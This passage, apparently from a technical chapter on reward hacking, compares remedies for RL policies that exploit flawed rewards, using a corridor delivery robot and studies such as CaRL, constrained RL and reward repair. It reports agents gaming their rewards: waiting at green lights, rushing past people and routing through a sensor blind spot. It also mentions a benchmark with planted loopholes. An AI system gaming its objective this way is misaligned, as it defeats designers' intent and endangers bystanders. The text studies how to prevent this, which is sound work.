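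- **Staged encounters:** on a fresh set, the policy does at least as well as the cloned policy for every type of encounter, and reaches a minimum pass rate agreed in advance.
- **Watched episodes:** reviewers find no unacceptable behaviour among the highest-reward episodes or in a random sample. If 300 random episodes contain none, the true rate is probably below 1%.
- **Paired tests:** the reward doesn't favour any of the bad behaviour seen during training over its corrected version.
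- **Longer training:** the outcome measure holds steady when training continues well past the chosen checkpoint.

A high return can't make up for failing one of these, because the acceptance test would then be another weighted sum. Planting a loophole is a useful extra check. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into computer tasks so that a program can reliably recognise when an agent uses one. The corridor's designers could add a patch of simulated floor where the close-pass penalty doesn't apply and count how often the robot speeds up there. A policy that doesn't exploit the patch may still have other exploits.

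Any test becomes less reliable with repeated attempts. If an unsafe policy has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten such policies passes is 40%. The designers should therefore use new encounters after a rejection.

None of the four checkpoints in the invented log would pass. The last has the highest return but fails almost half its encounters. The checkpoint from update 200 does best at the doors but still crashes once in 100 trips, ten times the limit. The designers should correct the close-pass term and restart from the cloned policy, because the later checkpoints have learned to speed past people.

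## Alternatives to a fixed weighted sum

Correcting the corridor robot's close-pass term would remove one exploit, but the reward would still be a sum, so enough progress could offset any amount of risk. Designers can instead change how the terms combine, let training set the weights, learn corrections from people, or restrict the policy directly.

### Multiplying penalties and ending the episode

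Roach is a driving policy trained with PPO in the CARLA simulator. Its reward is a sum of terms that measure how closely the car's speed, position and heading match targets set by a hand-written driving program. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach and found that it sometimes learned to wait at a green light until it turned red. Waiting also carried no risk of a crash. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

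Their own reward pays only for progress along the route:

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

Here $\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in step t, and each $p_{i,t}$ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1. A collision, running a red light or stop sign, leaving the road, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or standing still for over 90 seconds ends the episode. T is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 otherwise. Lesser faults reduce the progress reward:

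| Fault | Penalty factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Drifting from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 to 0 as the excess reaches 8 km/h |
| On course to hit something within a second | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable movement | Loses 1/12 for each of six limits broken |

A car that covers 0.04% of the route while driving 2 km/h too fast and heading for a collision earns 0.04 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.015 points. A stationary car earns nothing at any light, and the whole route is worth only 100 points, so the car gains nothing by waiting.

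CaRL starts from random weights, without behavior cloning. The table shows its driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The mini-batch size is the number of samples in each gradient step.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With small batches, CaRL's reward did worse than Roach's, probably because it gives the policy little guidance on how to drive. With large batches, the Roach policy got stuck standing still on many routes, where it kept collecting the position and heading rewards. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches smooth the gradient and make such traps harder to escape. Roach's score may also have fallen partly because batches four times as large give a quarter as many updates from the same 10 million samples, and the policy was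 only starting to accelerate when training ended. But CaRL's score rose despite the same reduction in updates.

Large batches also let many simulators run in parallel. CaRL scored 64 with 300 million samples, while a similar set-up scored 31 with 10 million. A policy cloned from a rule-based planner scored 62. The planner scored 73, but it had the unfair advantage of knowing which dangerous scenario was coming. All these systems received perfect information about their surroundings. The experiments don't show how the reward would work after cloning, though a cloned policy should need fewer hints because it can already drive.

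Multiplication doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. In CARLA, completing a route earns 100 points, crashing halfway earns 49 and staying parked earns 0, so the reward fails the earlier check that crashing should score below parking. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that the policy wouldn't learn to avoid driving early in training. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of future progress, which shrinks to almost nothing towards the end of the route. With 1% of the route left, a crash loses only 2 points. Discounting weakens the deterrent further. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, all future progress is worth about as much as the next ten seconds of driving.

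The reward had a related flaw in a second simulator, nuPlan, where scenes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes early. A car that had finished had no reward left to lose, and PPO learned to drive aggressively, so Jaeger and colleagues added a survival bonus worth up to 60 of the 100 points. They also tried adding the comfort, speed and time-to-collision terms instead of multiplying them, in the same proportions as nuPlan's own score. This raised the score from 91.3 to 93.9 in recorded traffic, though with twice as many training samples. A similar sum did worse in early CARLA tests because cars learned not to drive. Cars can't do that in nuPlan because they start at the human driver's speed.

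For the delivery robot, multiplication would remove the reward for rushing past people. If a close pass halves the progress reward, the robot earns 0.5 instead of 1 for the metre beside a person, whatever its speed. But it has no reason to slow down unless the factor also depends on speed. Multiplication works much like the gate that credited brevity only to correct answers.

### Learning the weight from a limit

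Designers often find it easier to name an acceptable level of harm than a weight. A *constrained Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus one or more costs, each with a limit. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the goal as the highest expected return among policies whose expected costs stay within their limits. For one cost with limit b, the *Lagrangian* turns this into a single quantity:

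$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big)$$

$J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected total cost, and λ is the weight on the cost, known as a multiplier. Training alternates between changing the policy to raise L and changing the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - b)\big)$$

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

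Suppose the cost is the number of steps per trip that the delivery robot spends within half a metre of someone, and the limit is 20. With λ starting at 0.10 and η = 0.01, three updates might go like this:

| Update | Measured cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.01 × (30 − 20) = +0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.01 × (24 − 20) = +0.04 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.01 × (15 − 20) = −0.05 | 0.19 |

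The designers didn't have to guess the final weight, but they still chose to count steps, set the distance threshold at half a metre and set the limit at 20. The robot may have cut the count from 30 to 15 just by doubling its speed, and the algorithm would relax the weight because 15 is below the limit.

Collisions are a better cost because a limit of 0.001 per trip expresses the acceptable risk directly, without the arithmetic that led to a penalty of 19,990. But such a rare event is hard to measure. A robot exactly at this limit will have no crashes in 37% of batches of 1,000 trips, and λ will fall after each of those batches. The step size η is also hard to choose. If the robot crashes once in 100 trips and η = 1, each update adds only 0.009 to λ, so λ needs about 111,000 updates to reach 1,000. A much larger η gets there sooner, but λ may overshoot and leave the robot parked until it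 comes down again.

Gu and colleagues note that methods with learned multipliers need tuning and can suffer from a poor starting point. Their alternative has no multiplier and instead computes one gradient that improves the reward and another that reduces the cost. If the two are more than 90° apart, it removes the part of each that opposes the other, then combines them. With a reward gradient of (2, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1), the plain average is (0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to the safety gradient and so doesn't improve safety. After the correction, the gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 1), improves both reward and safety. The method balanced the two better than several established methods on two sets of simulated tasks.

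A constraint on expected cost still allows a policy to be very safe on most trips and reckless on a few. Learning the weight does not always prevent hacking either. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a Lagrangian variant collapsed into brief guesses.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward for success alone may be too sparse to learn from, but hints can distort the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that doesn't. The designer picks any function Φ (phi) that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds

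$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over three steps, the discounted hints add up to

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\gamma^2\Phi_2 - \gamma\Phi_1) + (\gamma^3\Phi_3 - \gamma^2\Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

Over any number of steps, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, only −Φ₀ is left. The policy doesn't affect where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

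Suppose the delivery robot's real reward is 20 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step, and its potential is the number of metres covered. With γ = 1, the robot gains 1 point for each metre it moves forward and loses 1 for each metre it rolls back, so moving back and forth gains nothing. When the episode ends, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts all the points the robot has gained from it. A successful trip then scores 18, parking scores −5 and crashing halfway scores −11. The original reward, which counted progress as an outcome, ranked the crash above parking. If the designers forget the final deduction, the crashed robot keeps its 10 points and crashing again ranks above parking.

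The acceptable risk is still far too high. Ignoring the time penalty, driving scores higher than parking as long as fewer than two in three trips end in a crash. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, even if that policy exploits the reward.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what PPO will learn in a limited time. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store a value for each action, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with better values. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics projects have used simpler forms of reward shaping that lack the guarantee.

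Sometimes the designer does want to change the best policy. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm with PPO to reach past two pillars whose width and exact position it couldn't observe. A collision penalty is zero whether the arm passes a millimetre or ten centimetres from a pillar, and the wider path takes longer, so the arm trained with only that penalty left just 9.6 mm of clearance. Hao then added a penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar, which grew with the square of the intrusion, and the clearance rose to 47.9 mm. When the pillars' radius was increased from 30 to 55 mm, the arm still reached its goal safely more than 88% of the time, compared with under 10% without the added penalty.

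Raising the collision penalty by a factor of 25 to 50 produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The proximity penalty made the path about 19% longer, which a designer has to accept. For the delivery robot, keeping a comfortable distance from people is likewise part of the objective and should go into the true reward. Metres covered helps guide the robot to the far end, so it belongs in the potential.

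### Repairing the reward with comparisons

People can often see that a robot is misbehaving without knowing which term to change. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from it and from a reference policy, such as a cloned one.
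3. Ask which run is better in each pair.
4. Train a network to output a correction for each step, so that the corrected totals match the answers. Then repeat.

Many corrections would fit the answers, so the method favors small, targeted ones. Where the written reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the method discourages any change. Where the ranking is wrong, it is meant to lower the worse run's score and leave the better run's score alone. This suits rewards that score an exploit too highly. Without these two restrictions, the correction raised the score of whatever the reference policy did, and later policies repeated that policy's mistakes.

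Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. It matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward entirely from comparisons, on all four tasks. After two rounds of repair, it was clearly ahead on three tasks and tied with one alternative on traffic. It also did better than the reference policy on every task, and it worked nearly as well with a randomly weighted reference policy.

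Each round took 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. The researchers paired every run from one policy with every run from the other, so 19 runs from each gave 361 pairs. A program that knew the true reward judged the pairs, with some random error. At 30 seconds per answer, people would need 3 hours for the smallest round and 52 hours for the largest, and they might make more mistakes. Performance on the tomato task fell when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which would reduce the program's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%, for example.

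The method can also stop correcting the reward too early. Suppose that at a half-open door the written reward ranks speeding up first, then slowing down, keeping pace and stopping, while people would rank stopping first and speeding up last. The reference policy keeps pace. In the first round, people prefer keeping pace to speeding up, so the correction lowers the score for speeding up. The next policy slows down. People prefer that to keeping pace, and the written reward already ranks the two in that order, so the correction doesn't change again. The final policy slows down at the door, and people never see the robot stop, which they would prefer.

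A repaired reward can also fail under further training. On the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated when a new policy trained on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair. The method also failed to reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task when the starting reward was a random network with no information about the task.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

The KL penalty on actions can miss a small change in behaviour that has large consequences. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw et al., 2023) therefore compares the two policies' *occupancy measures*, the share of time each policy spends taking each action in each state.

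Suppose the corridor has a side passage at its midpoint. The cloned policy takes it on 1% of runs and the fine-tuned policy on 99%, because the robot's close-pass sensor doesn't work there. Only one decision out of 200 has changed, but the share of time spent in the side passage has risen from 0.5% to 49.5%. The KL divergence is 4.5 at that decision and 0.02 when averaged over the run. A policy that nudges every steering command left and right by a fifth of its usual spread has the same average, although it follows almost the same path as the cloned policy.

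In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw et al. (2025) measure such changes with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which squares the change in each state's share of time, divides it by the reference policy's share, and sums the results. If only places count as states, the divergence is about 48 for the side passage and close to zero for the nudges. They call a policy reward hacking if it does worse than the reference policy on the true objective, even though the written and true rewards are correlated on the reference policy's behaviour. This definition is much less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Laidlaw et al. also prove that penalising the χ² divergence in occupancy can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

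A real robot has too many possible states to list, so the method trains a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and estimates the divergence from its output. *Correlated Proxies* reports better true performance with occupancy penalties in every test environment. Action penalties were hard to tune in some environments because a weight large enough to stop the hacking also stopped the policy from improving.

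The evidence for penalizing differences in visited states is stronger than the evidence for using χ² divergence to measure them. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched for the best penalty on the traffic and insulin tasks, they found that it was a KL divergence between occupancy measures. A more basic limit they found is that staying close to a poor reference policy produces poor performance. Their reference policies were weaker than Laidlaw's, and repairing the reward worked better than any of these penalties, even though they had used the true reward to choose the penalty's settings.

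Dividing by the reference policy's share also makes the penalty very large in states that policy rarely visits, whether they are good or bad. If the operators almost never waited in an alcove to let someone pass, the penalty would discourage the robot from learning to do so. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead trains the policy to do well under the worst reward that is still sufficiently correlated with the written one.

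### Blocking unsafe actions

All the methods so far work through training, so a policy can still do something dangerous while it learns. A safety filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built one that changes the action as little as possible. It first learns from recorded steps how an action a affects a measured quantity c, such as closeness to an obstacle:

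$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s) \cdot a$$

A network outputs the sensitivities g(s). If the policy proposes action μ and c must stay below a limit C, the nearest safe action is

$$a^* = \mu - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g \cdot \mu + c - C}{g \cdot g}\right)$$

Suppose the delivery robot is 0.55 metres from a person standing still, and its policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second towards them. The limit is 0.5 metres, and the next decision is a tenth of a second away. Closeness is the negative of distance, so c = −0.55, C = −0.5 and g = 0.1. Then λ = (0.1 − 0.55 + 0.5)/0.01 = 5, and the filter reduces the speed to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 metres per second, which leaves the robot exactly 0.5 metres away at the next decision.

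Dalal and colleagues report no violations during training in their simulated tasks. The filter needed 1,000 episodes of random actions beforehand, which would be unsafe in a corridor full of people. The formula also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time and that the robot can correct a problem within a step or so. A heavy robot may be unable to halve its speed in a tenth of a second, so the limit needs a safety margin.

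The model also assumes that c changes only through the robot's action, which isn't true in the corridor. If the robot stands still, the model predicts no change in c, even when somebody is walking straight at the robot. The designers would have to add a forecast of people's movement. No filter can react to a person it can't detect behind a door, and Hao makes the same point about the hidden pillars.

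A filter doesn't fix the reward, so PPO will still push the robot as close to the limit as the filter allows. If the designers train with the filter on, they should keep it on afterwards, because the policy may have learned to rely on it. PPO should compute its probability ratios from the action the policy proposed, not the action the filter substituted, or the ratios will be wrong.

### Choosing a remedy

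Most of these methods can be combined. The delivery robot could use metres covered as a potential, a constraint on collisions and a filter for people it can see. The best starting point depends on what the monitoring and paired tests have found:

| Symptom | Remedy to try first | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The policy waits or goes in circles to collect reward | Pay a fixed total for progress and multiply it by penalty factors | A crash near the end loses very little |
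| The designers know the acceptable rate of harm but keep retuning its weight | A constraint with a learned multiplier | The policy may game the cost measure, and rare harms are hard to estimate |
| The policy needs hints, but the hints change the task | Potential-based shaping | Any exploit in the underlying reward stays |
| The policy avoids contact by the narrowest margin | A proximity penalty in the true reward | Longer routes, and a margin that someone has to choose |
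| People recognise the bad behaviour but can't write a rule for it | Repair the reward with comparisons | Many judgements, and good options that nobody gets to compare |
| A few changed actions lead a good cloned policy into unfamiliar situations | Penalise differences in visited states | Useful but rare behaviour becomes harder to learn |
| One unsafe action would be unacceptable, even during training | A safety filter | Hazards that the sensors or the model miss |
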